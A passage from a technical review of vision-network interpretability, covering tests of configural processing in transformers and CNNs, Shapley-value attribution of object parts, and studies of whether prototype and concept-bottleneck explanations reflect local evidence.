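| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1 of 72 | 1.4% | 0–7% |

The standard error of a score $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/72}$, or between 4 and 6 percentage points for the first four models. The 54-point gap between SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 is far too large to be sampling error, although their ImageNet accuracies differ by less than 1.5 points. The gap between that ViT and ResNet-50 is only five pairs, which is weak evidence that self-attention by itself makes a network more sensitive to configuration.

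Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, which reduced the standard error to at most 1.3 points. Across the 86 models, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the ranking is reliable for images of this kind. Both tests used the same nine animals, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking would hold for bicycles, whose rigid parts differ more from one another than the legs of a wolf and a bear do.

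The best models did almost as well as people, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds before choosing among nine icons. ResNet-50 would have recognised about one pair by guessing alone, but it recognised 12, so even a standard convolutional network must use some information about how the squares fit together.

A low CSS can also mean that a network is bad at recognising black paintings of animals. If a network recognises 49% of the images, and success on one image of a pair is independent of success on the other, its CSS will be about 24%, close to the score of the label-trained ViT. A network that ignores arrangement but always finds one of the two animals will recognise 50% of the images and have a CSS of zero. Accuracy on single images would therefore help interpret a low score. Doshi and colleagues say that even models with a poor CSS can classify single anagram images successfully, which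 suggests that the unfamiliar painted style is not the main problem.

The models also produced their answers in different ways. SigLIP compared each image with text prompts for the nine categories, while the label-trained networks chose among ImageNet classes, which Doshi and colleagues then grouped into those categories. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because DINOv2 used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels and still reached 61.1%. A giant EVA-CLIP model, which also learned to match images to text, reached the same 77.8% as SigLIP with an ImageNet classifier.

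### What raises the score

Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all increased shape bias substantially but had little effect on CSS. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for only about 41% of the variance in CSS.

The choice of position code had a larger effect. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for absolute position to each patch token. In a version with rotary position embedding (RoPE), the network instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position. If $R$ stands for the rotation, the match between a query at position $p_i$ and a key at position $p_j$ is

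$$(R_{p_i}q_i)^{\top}(R_{p_j}k_j)=q_i^{\top}R_{p_j-p_i}k_j$$

With RoPE, the match between two patches depends on position only through the displacement from one to the other. A head that has learned to attend from a saddle to a wheel some distance below it can therefore apply the same rule anywhere in the image, much as a convolutional kernel does. The label-trained ViT-B/16 recognised 37 of 72 pairs with standard RoPE, compared with 17 without RoPE. Variants of RoPE reached 35 to 38, and another relative position code reached 28.

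This comparison isolates the effect of the position code only if the versions were otherwise trained the same way. Still, it makes it hard to claim that training on labels prevents a transformer from learning configuration. Sampling error alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between 37 pairs and DINOv2's 44.

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training objectives that link local views to global ones. DINOv2, for example, trains a student network that sees a small crop of an image to match the output of a teacher network that sees a larger view of it. Models such as SigLIP learn to match a photograph to a caption, which may mention several things in the photograph.

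This explanation is plausible, but the same objective could have the opposite effect. If a crop contains only tyre tread, the student has to infer the whole bicycle from the tread. That rewards recognising an object from a small piece, and Hermann and colleagues found that small crops made label-trained networks rely more on texture. A direct test would train the same transformer on the same photographs with and without the objective. Comparing the 86 models can't isolate the objective's effect because they differ in too many other ways, including the amount and variety of their training images.

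### What BagNet's failure rules out

A network might pass the test by using the seams between squares. Two squares that meet in the wolf image may form an ear that is absent from the elephant image, and a network could recognise the ear without relating it to anything else. Doshi and colleagues call this strategy "border hacking" and use BagNets as a control. A BagNet's patches can cross a seam, but each one is at most 33 pixels wide, so the network can't relate distant features.

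BagNet-33 classifies 61.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly but recognised only four of the anagram pairs. This is good evidence that averaging over patches of this size is not enough to recognise them. However, some of the failure may be because BagNets depend heavily on the surfaces found in photographs and may be especially bad at recognising images in black paint.

Other local strategies remain possible. Each square in the anagram is 64 pixels wide, so a region 100 pixels wide can contain large pieces of several neighbouring squares, perhaps enough for an eye, an ear and part of a snout. A network that recognised the wolf from this region would be sensitive to the arrangement of the face, but could do so without using the legs or tail. A network could also rely on the single most distinctive seam. A BagNet would dilute the evidence from that seam by averaging it with evidence from the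 rest of the image.

The test also can't distinguish recognition by parts from recognition of the whole figure. The grid squares don't line up with the animals' body parts, so one square may contain half an ear and a piece of back. A network could detect a trunk, a head and four legs and check their layout, or it could respond to the elephant's overall form without representing a trunk. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly examine how networks build objects out of parts.

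### Restricting attention to near or distant patches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through self-attention, so an experimenter can block exchanges over certain distances and see whether the network still recognises the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They blocked exchanges in one layer at a time and measured distance in steps along the grid's rows and columns.

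Allowing each patch to attend only to patches within one or two steps greatly reduced CSS and changed the final class token, especially when the restriction applied to a middle layer. Allowing each patch to attend only to patches farther away had little or no effect. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, but its CSS also had less room to fall because it recognised only 17 pairs to begin with.

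Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient. But of the 256 patches, at most 13 are within two steps of any given patch, including the patch itself. The near condition, which allows attention only within that range, therefore blocks about 95% of the possible exchanges between patches, while the far condition, which allows attention only beyond it, blocks about 5%. Some of the difference in results could come from the number of patches available rather than their distance. A better control would let each patch attend to 13 distant ones.

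The distances are also short. Two steps are 28 pixels, so the near condition confines most patches roughly to their own anagram square and its edges. The experiment shows that information has to travel farther than this, but not that it has to cross the whole animal.

Changing a single layer may have little effect in a deep network, because other layers can compensate. Doshi and colleagues therefore also blocked long-range attention in all layers before a given point, or in all layers after it. Across four sizes of DINOv2, the final class token changed most when the blocked layers included the middle ones. This strengthens the evidence for the role of the middle layers, although a changed class token does not always mean a changed label.

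### From shared squares to a shared category

Convolutional networks have no attention to restrict, so Doshi and colleagues compared them with transformers by measuring how similarly each layer represents two images. They used 60 pairs of each of three types:

- the same squares showing different animals, such as a wolf and its elephant anagram
- different squares showing different animals
- different squares showing the same animal

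In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made of the same squares had the most similar representations. Just past the middle of the network, two images of the same animal became more similar than two images of different animals. By the final layers, sharing all 16 squares no longer made two images of different animals more similar. In every layer of ResNet-50, shared squares affected similarity more than shared category did.

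The study defines the influence of the squares as how much more similar images of two different animals are when they are made of the same squares. The influence of category is how much more similar images are when they show the same animal. Across all models, CSS correlated at −0.70 with the influence of the squares and at 0.80 with the influence of category in the last layer.

These correlations follow partly from how the measures are defined. A model that classifies both members of an anagram correctly must give them different outputs, so its last layer can hardly represent them as nearly identical. The evidence from DINOv2 is somewhat more independent because the model learned its features without labels. The correlation between CSS and the influence of category was even higher for DINOv2, at 0.94, but the study includes only eight versions of the model. The change from layer to layer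 is more informative than any of these correlations because it occurs where the attention experiment also locates it.

Heat maps suggest that a square's role also changes. When Doshi and colleagues computed a heat map for one animal in DINOv2-B/14 and rearranged it in the same way as the squares, it did not match the heat map for the other animal. So a square that matters for the wolf may matter little for the elephant, which is a problem for any method that assigns importance to image content without considering its surroundings.

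*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract, separates what each patch token represents about position from what it represents about content. In models with a high CSS, the positions keep their geometric relations into the deeper layers, while long-range exchanges change the content. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that patch positions become harder to read in the deeper layers of a label-trained ViT.

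But keeping the positions does not seem to be enough. Wen and colleagues found that positions stay readable in a masked autoencoder (MAE), which also did best on their odd-one-out test. Yet Doshi and colleagues say that learning to fill in missing pixels does not by itself produce the shift from squares to category. A classifier added to an MAE may therefore make little use of those positions.

### Training in which only the arrangement helps

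Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained networks to identify patterns made of letters. One version of the task required the networks to use local cues, and another required them to use the spatial relations between the elements. The networks that learned the relations coped better with rotated and enlarged patterns and with new elements.

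When both kinds of cue were available, the networks relied mainly on spatial relations. In cue-conflict images, by contrast, networks trained on ImageNet usually rely mostly on texture. One likely reason is that a texture such as fur is a useful cue from almost any angle, so learning spatial relations helps less with ordinary photographs than with letter patterns. Networks may therefore learn configuration when it is the more reliable cue in their training images.

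Sensitivity to the relations appeared in later layers and didn't require feedback connections. The findings extended to images of faces, consistent with the sensitivity to spacing that Strehle and colleagues found in face-trained networks. Configural processing therefore doesn't require self-attention or very large image collections. However, letter patterns are much simpler than photographs, and the results show only that a network can learn configural processing, not that ImageNet classifiers normally do.

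### Filling in fragmented images

Changing the visible parts of an image can show which of them an MAE uses to reconstruct a hidden region. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed an MAE symmetrical patterns of dots with one dot hidden. When they moved the matching dot on the other side by up to 12 pixels, the reconstructed dot moved too. It became fainter when they disrupted the symmetry of the other dots. Everything near the hidden dot stayed the same each time, so the network must have used distant context.

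Li and colleagues then tested shapes for which local and global cues suggest different completions. In a cross with one arm hidden, extending the nearby edges gives a straight boundary, while symmetry requires a fourth arm. In a circle with lobes around its edge, the choice is between a smooth curve and another lobe. They compared three versions of the MAE, one with no further training, one trained further on 100,000 natural images, and one trained further on texturised versions of those images, in which the layout of the objects was scrambled. The table gives the average squared error against each possible completion, and a lower error means the network's output was closer to that completion.

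| Further training | Cross, straight edge | Cross, fourth arm | Lobed circle, smooth curve | Lobed circle, extra lobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Natural images | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Texturised images | 0.007 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.122 |

After training on images without a coherent layout, the network almost always continued the nearest edge of the cross. The visible input was identical in every case, so the change must come from training. Like the results of Jang and colleagues, this suggests that networks use arrangement when their training images make it useful. Each row comes from a single network, so the study doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. The preference for symmetry was also weak for the lobed circle, even before training on the texturised images.

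No single component seems to be responsible for completing figures. Li and colleagues switched off each of the 128 attention heads in the part of the MAE that reconstructs the image. The 16 heads that mattered most for continuing a contour included none of the 16 that mattered most for accurately placing the edges of a Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs make people see the edges of a square that isn't there.

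Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, studied a similar choice in BEiT, a transformer that fills each hidden patch with an entry from a fixed visual vocabulary. They generated 10,000 images of black darts, which are triangles with a notch in one side, and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled it with black and so completed the triangle. To find where this preference arises, they projected the output $o_c$ of each component $c$ onto the difference between the vocabulary entries for black and white:

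$$A(c)=o_c^{\top}(w_{\text{black}}-w_{\text{white}})$$

A positive value favours the complete triangle. The total stayed near zero until the last layer, although one attention head in the first layer already favoured the triangle slightly. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced that head's output to 30% of normal, the network tended to restore the notch instead.

This is good evidence that the head affects the completion, but weaker evidence that BEiT prefers convex figures. The hidden notch is a triangle with black along two sides and white along the third. Two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so a simple rule that copied the most common neighbouring colour would also fill the notch with black.

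The emphasis on the last layer may be compatible with the importance of the middle layers in DINOv2, because the two methods measure different things. The projection shows when a preference becomes readable in the output vocabulary, while blocking attention shows when the network depends on information from elsewhere. A transformer could relate the parts of a figure in its middle layers and turn the result into an answer only at the end.

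### Recognising silhouettes as people do

If sensitivity to configuration made networks process images as people do, models with a high CSS should also make human-like mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on four tasks that involve grouping or completing visual elements. In one task, the models had to name 80 silhouettes that ten people had also tried to name.

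Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of these shared errors with people as consistently as people did with each other. SigLIP and CLIP both learned to match images to text. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared little of their error pattern, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of consistency. So a model can recognise most anagrams and still tend to get different silhouettes wrong from those that people do.

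A piece of the outline may be enough to name a silhouette, as in the silhouettes of Kubilius and colleagues, so Athreya and Malladi go too far in treating the task as a test of completing global shape. Athreya and Malladi's readout also made the task easier for the 15 models that only turn images into feature vectors, because it assigned each silhouette to the class with the nearest average representation, computed from separate examples. The high accuracies therefore don't overturn the earlier findings about silhouettes, and they provide little evidence about configuration.

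The study does agree with Doshi and colleagues that training matters. MAE and BEiT were the least consistent with people on silhouettes, although both can complete simple figures. But the ranking of models changed from task to task, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62, so it would be unwise to treat one test score as a general measure of how holistically a model processes images.

### Faces that remain after shuffling

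People often see faces in electrical sockets and wood grain. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used photographs of such objects to test whether models need the arrangement of a face to answer "human" when the choices are human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. They took 400 regions that people had judged to look like a non-human face and compared the models' answers for each original region with their answers after it was cut into 64 shuffled tiles or replaced with its average colour.

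The table gives the share of "human" answers. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL give written answers to questions about images, while CLIP picks the category text that best matches the image.

| Model | Description of the categories | Face-like region | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Kinds of face | 59.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Kinds of face, with a hint that the image may contain one | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
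| Qwen2-VL | Kinds of face | 51.2% | 59.0% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Kinds of face | 43.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Four texts per category | 35.5% | 19.8% | 0% |

With the first description, CLIP answered "human" about twice as often after the face had been shuffled. The only alternative to a kind of face was "none of the above", which describes nothing that CLIP could match to an image, so this result may not contradict the high scores of text-trained transformers on anagrams. The anagrams avoid this problem because the correct answer is always a specific animal. When the alternative described non-face content, such as a texture or pattern, CLIP answered "human" less often for shuffled regions than for intact ones.

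LLaVA-1.5 processes images with a CLIP transformer, and under the first description its answers followed the arrangement much better than CLIP's did. Such a transformer's features can therefore contain information about arrangement that the final answer does not use. The wording may also affect CSS for models such as SigLIP, which choose their answers by comparing images with text. A high CSS shows that a model can use arrangement to choose between animals when asked in a particular way, but it might rely on other evidence when the categories or their descriptions change.

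## Whether one part's contribution can be separated from the rest

A vision transformer that recognises most anagrams must use how the squares are arranged, so it is hard to say how much any one square contributed to its answer. An explanation such as "wheel, importance 0.6" has the same problem, because it assumes that the wheels make a contribution of their own (separability) and that the evidence came from the region shown (locality).

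### Several correct scores for the same wheels

Suppose that a network's logit for "bicycle" is 0 when the image contains neither the wheels nor the frame, 2 with the wheels alone, 1 with the frame alone, and 6 with both. Adding the wheels to the empty scene raises the logit by 2, and removing them from the complete bicycle lowers it by 5. Both numbers correctly measure the wheels' effect, the first without the frame and the second with it.

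Removing the frame from the complete bicycle lowers the logit from 6 to 2. The two removal effects, 5 and 4, therefore sum to 9, although the parts together raised the logit by only 6. If $v(S)$ is the logit when the image contains the set of parts $S$, the size of the interaction is

$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{wheels})-v(\text{frame})+v(\text{neither})=6-2-1+0=3$$

These 3 points appear only when both parts are present. Removing either part loses all 3, so the sum of the removal effects includes them twice. The sum of the effects of adding each part alone to an empty scene leaves them out.

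The Shapley value is a compromise between the two. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game. In this case the parts are the players. One adds them to the image in every possible order and averages each part's effect over the orders. The wheels add 2 if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 3.5. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

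$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. Kumar and Ahuja note that ConceptSHAP scores its concepts with Shapley values.

| Measure | Wheels | Frame | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the part first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of removing it from the whole | 5 | 4 | 9 |
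| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Shapley values always sum to the total change in the logit, which makes them attractive as shares of the credit. But they hide the interaction by giving half of it to each part. A purely additive network in which the wheels always add 3.5 and the frame always adds 2.5 would have the same Shapley values as the first network. Removing the wheels would leave a logit of 2.5 in the additive network but 1 in the first, so someone who knows only the Shapley values can't predict the result.

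The four logits also don't show how much of the interaction depends on layout. Suppose an experimenter moved the wheels above the saddle. If the logit stayed at 6, the network would need both parts but ignore their positions. If it fell to 3, the whole interaction would depend on the arrangement, and 1.5 of the 3.5 points credited to the wheels would come from their position relative to the frame.

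### When the measures agree

In an additive network, every part has the same effect in every context, so the three measures give the same number. With several parts and interactions only between pairs, the logit is

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}I_{ij}$$

Part $i$ then contributes $a_i$ if it is added first and $a_i+\sum_j I_{ij}$ if it is added last. Its Shapley value is halfway between, at $a_i+\tfrac12\sum_j I_{ij}$. If the part's interactions are small in total compared with $a_i$, the choice of measure hardly matters and the part's score is well defined. But many weak interactions can add up. A part that has an interaction of 0.3 with each of ten others has a 3-point gap between its first and last contributions, the same as the bicycle's wheels.

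Brendel and Bethge found that the effects of masking distant regions were nearly additive in VGG-16, which supports giving those regions separate scores in that network. They found stronger interactions in deeper networks, where such scores are less reliable. If a network responds to relative layout, the measures of a part's contribution must disagree for some images, because the effect of a wheel in a given place depends on where the frame is.

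Interactions can also be negative. Suppose either wheel alone raises the logit by 5 and the second wheel adds nothing. Removing one wheel then has no effect, although removing both lowers the logit by 5. An experimenter who removed one wheel at a time would conclude that the network didn't use wheels. The Shapley value would give each wheel 2.5, which better answers the question of whether wheels matter at all.

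Even an additive network may add up features that people would not name as parts. BagNet is additive over distant patches, yet much of its evidence for a tench comes from fingers. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier whose logit is the exact sum of contributions from concepts that it learns without labels. Some of these concepts did not match the annotated object parts. For example, the annotations did not include a ship's mast and were too coarse for the blaze on a dog's face.

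An exact sum does not guarantee separate contributions either. In FaCT, the contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$ is its amount $U$ at each position multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{contribution}^c_k=\sum_{i,j}\tilde W(U)_{i,j,k}\,U_{i,j,k}$$

The weight $\tilde W$ depends on the amounts of the other concepts too. In the bicycle example, let $w$ and $f$ be 1 when the wheels and frame are present and 0 when they are absent, so that the logit is $2w+f+3wf$. When both are present, writing the logit as $(2+3f)w+f$ gives the wheels 5 points and the frame 1, while writing it as $2w+(1+3w)f$ gives them 2 and 4. Both divisions add up to 6. FaCT's architecture determines which division to use, so the analyst doesn't have to choose. But a concept's contribution may still vary between photographs, and it may differ from the effect of removing the concept.

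### Removing a part from a photograph

All of these measures require the network's output for an incomplete object, and a suitable image is hard to make. If an experimenter paints grey discs over a bicycle's wheels, the round outlines remain and the network may still detect them. A grey rectangle hides the outlines but also covers part of the frame.

The result is also unlike any real image, as with the deletion of concepts. Kumar and Ahuja point to work in which attackers exploited this by changing how a model behaved on unnatural inputs, which hid its reliance on features it was not supposed to use.

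One solution is to fill the hole with plausible content. Instead of using a single altered image, the experimenter averages the logit $z$ over many realistic images $X$ that agree with the original on the visible parts:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[z(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Kumar and Ahuja consider averaging over possible contents more accurate than a constant fill, but it takes much more computation. Averaging also changes what is measured when parts usually occur together. If the frame is visible, most realistic ways of filling the hole contain wheels. Suppose 90% do. The average logit for the frame alone is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, and the effect of removing the wheels shrinks from 5 to 0.5. This smaller number is useful for measuring how much the visible wheels add to what the frame already implies, but it is a poor guide to how the network would respond to a photograph of a bicycle without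 wheels.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth's *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids the problem by using objects designed so that parts can be missing. Its generated images show cartoon-like birds made from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. Its 50 species are a random selection from the 2,592 possible combinations. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

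The training images included birds with missing parts. If several species matched the remaining parts, the training target gave them equal probability. Removing a beak at test time therefore produced a kind of image the network had been trained to handle. Because the images are computer-generated, the removal also left no hole or mask.

To test an explanation, Hesse and colleagues removed each of the five parts in turn and recorded how far the logit for the correct species fell. They then compared the order of these drops with the order of the explanation's part scores. For a heat map, a part's score was the sum of the values inside it. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, the result over $N$ images is

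$$\text{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

An explanation that ranks the parts perfectly scores 1, and one whose ranking is unrelated to the drops scores 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and found that all of them were weak on this test. Many methods were reasonably good at identifying the important parts, but not at ranking them by importance. BagNet had the best average score across this test and others, such as whether the explanation includes all the important parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest that heat maps suit BagNet because it processes pixels more independently, as we would expect from the argument about additivity.

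FunnyBirds offers two explanations for the weak rankings. The methods may be bad at communicating importance, or a heat map may be too simple a description of the network. The second could mean that the effect of one part depends on the others, but the task doesn't require this. A network could give each species 10 points for every part that matches. When parts are removed, the species compatible with all the remaining parts would then tie for first, and softmax would give them nearly equal probabilities, as the training target requires. All the species also have their parts in the same places, so the networks had little reason to learn configuration. This makes the dataset a fairly easy test for explanations by parts, so the poor rankings are more worrying.

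The dataset could help decide between the two explanations. It can show each bird with any subset of its five parts, which makes 32 versions, but this test uses only the complete bird and the five versions with one part missing. Removing pairs of parts as well would show how strongly the parts interact in each network.

The test also defines a part's "true" importance as the effect of removing it from the whole, which is only one possible measure. A method that gave perfectly accurate Shapley values could rank the parts differently and lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually, which real networks may not do. The networks had also all learned from incomplete birds, and a network trained only on complete ones might depend more on having all the parts together.

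### The case for an average

Hesse and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that the only complete description of how a network works is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand, so an explanation has to leave something out. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the basketball or the players' jerseys may need only a score averaged over many contexts.

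The bicycle example gives this defence some support. The wheels score higher than the frame on every measure, so the claim that they matter more doesn't depend on which measure one chooses. The ranking of two parts is always the same on every measure if they are the only parts, because the same interaction is added to both. It may change when there is a third part. Suppose the bicycle also has a basket that always adds 3. The basket scores higher than the wheels if one adds each part to an empty scene (3 against 2), but lower if one removes each from the whole (3 against 5).

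An average is also less useful for a single photograph than for a large collection. A person who asks why the network called this image a bicycle usually wants to know what would have happened without the wheels, and a Shapley value of 3.5 is not the answer to that. Reporting the range from 2 to 5 alongside the average would take little extra work, since the Shapley calculation already uses both numbers. If the range were narrow, the average would be safe to use on its own.

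### Where the evidence comes from

Even a well-defined score may come from a different region than the one the explanation shows. The heat maps of ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares image parts with learned prototypes, come from a late layer with a coarse grid of positions. The software enlarges this grid and lays it over the photograph, so a high value at one position becomes a bright spot at the matching place in the photograph. But the receptive field behind that position can cover most of the image. In a vision transformer, self-attention can likewise put information about the frame into a patch token on the wheel. A bright spot over the wheel shows where the network stores the evidence, which may not be where it came from.

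Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested a related claim, that image patches a ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and found where it had matched a prototype, such as a bird's head. They then added noise designed to make the network find the head somewhere else. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach.

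They ran the test on 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if they could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Hoffmann and colleagues' result shows that a patch can match a "head" prototype without resembling a head, so the main problem is with the prototype's name. It does not show that other regions affect the match, because the noise was on the very patches that the network was comparing. A second experiment shows that the same problem can arise without an attack. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. The ResNet-18 version of ProtoPNet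 classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were.

If the network's accuracy on the other 100 species stayed at about 80%, its accuracy on the species whose photographs had previously been compressed must have fallen to around 9%. Compression artefacts had apparently become a major cue for those species. Yet the explanations showed patches of birds next to similar-looking patches of other birds, with no sign that compression mattered. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, largely corrected the problem.

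### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested locality directly. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew the box that ProtoPNet would show, which encloses the top 10% of values in the heat map. An algorithm then changed only the pixels outside the box to weaken the match as much as possible. If the evidence came only from inside the box, the match would stay the same.

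They applied the test to ProtoPNet and three later networks based on it. In the table, the shift of the box is the share of the area covered by the old and new boxes together that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Loss of match strength | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
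| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The matches clearly depended on pixels outside the box, most of all in ProtoPNet. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because these networks use many prototypes, and pixels outside one prototype's box may lie inside another's. The size of the receptive field seems to matter. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG-16, which has smaller receptive fields than the ResNet-34 in the table, the match weakened by only 7.0%.

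Sacha and colleagues also reduced this dependence by making two changes to training. They passed each image through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalised any difference between the two heat maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. Together, these changes reduced ProtoPNet's loss of match strength to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. The random rectangles alone reduced the loss of match strength to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Most of this network's sensitivity to the surroundings was therefore unnecessary for recognising birds.

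A box can also fail as an explanation because it contains the wrong part, no part or almost every part. Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes on FunnyBirds. Only 510 touched a part that was also in the prototype patch, such as a beak in both. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five of its five parts. Patches in this last group give little information about which part led to the classification.

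*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports that, for vision transformers, existing part-based models still assigned a part 75–95% of its original evidence after its pixels were masked.

### Concepts that depend on other parts

In a concept bottleneck model, the score for a named concept such as "yellow tail" should depend on the tail. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this first on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes varied independently, so a shape on the right gave no information about the shape on the left.

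Raman and colleagues searched for changes outside a shape's position that would most alter the model's prediction for that shape. All the models they compared had learned to name the shapes perfectly, but the changes they found altered the predicted probability of a concept by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The effect still grew with depth when they held the number of weights or the size of the receptive field constant.

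They then tried a milder treatment on these images and on real photographs. They measured how much a concept's predicted probability changed when they masked the concept's own region, and again when they masked the region of an unrelated concept. A model that respects locality should show a large change for its own region (first column) and almost none for the unrelated one (second column). The label-free model learns its concepts without concept labels, and the probabilistic model represents its uncertainty about each concept.

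| Images and model | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, standard model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, probabilistic model | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes, probabilistic model | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the first row, the adversarial search could completely reverse the seven-layer model's predictions by changing the image outside a shape's position, but hiding another shape hardly affected them. An adversarial search finds the worst possible change, which may have little to do with the evidence the network normally uses. The losses of match strength that Sacha and colleagues measured could therefore exaggerate how much of the evidence in an ordinary photograph comes from outside the box.

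Masking is closer to ordinary use, and its results for birds are more damaging. Hiding a bird's tail affected the prediction of the tail's colour hardly more than hiding an unrelated part did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer the tail's colour from the head or body. In everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons, hiding an object's own region had more effect, but hiding unrelated regions still had about two-thirds as much.

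Raman and colleagues suggest that the newer models can reduce the problem, since the probabilistic model's first number for everyday scenes is three times the second. But hiding an object changed the predicted probability of that object by only 0.024, so this model seems to rely little on the object itself when detecting it.

Correlations between concepts explain how this can happen. Suppose that a model knows some concepts perfectly, and that $s$ clues from these concepts each predict the tail's colour with an error of at most $\alpha$. If each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, Raman and colleagues show that a model could predict the tail's colour without using the tail, with an error of at most

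$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With five clues that are each 95% reliable and each present in half of the images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The 0.03 is correct only if the clues occur independently, which is unlikely for the markings of a single bird, so the bound may be too low. Still, training that rewards only correct concept labels does not favor the tail over a reliable clue elsewhere.

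People can infer a hidden tail from the rest of the bird, and Raman and colleagues accept that a model that does the same can make accurate predictions. They object that the concept then no longer explains anything. If the model predicts "yellow tail" because of the head, a user who reads the explanation will wrongly expect a bird with the same head and a brown tail to get a different score. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made predictions more consistent between images with the same concept label, so collecting photographs in which the parts vary more independently may be part of the solution.

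### Giving relations a score of their own

An explanation can list the interaction between the parts separately instead of dividing it among them. For the bicycle, it would give the wheels 2 points, the frame 1 and their interaction 3. These add up to 6, and a reader can use them to calculate the logit for any subset of the parts.

*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) develops explanations of this general kind for ImageNet classifiers. The method first uses a version of ACE to find the most important concepts for each class, such as the grille, bumper, wheel and ladder of a fire engine. It then represents an image as a graph whose nodes are these concepts, with each pair connected in both directions. Each connection records where the two concepts are in the image and has a learned weight for how strongly one depends on the other.

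A second network then processes the graph. In each layer, it updates the vector $f^i$ of concept $i$ with information from the other concepts:

$$f^i_{k+1}=W_1f^i_k+\sum_j W_3\,\big[e^c_{ji}W_2f^j_k,\ \text{edge}^{ji}_k\big]$$

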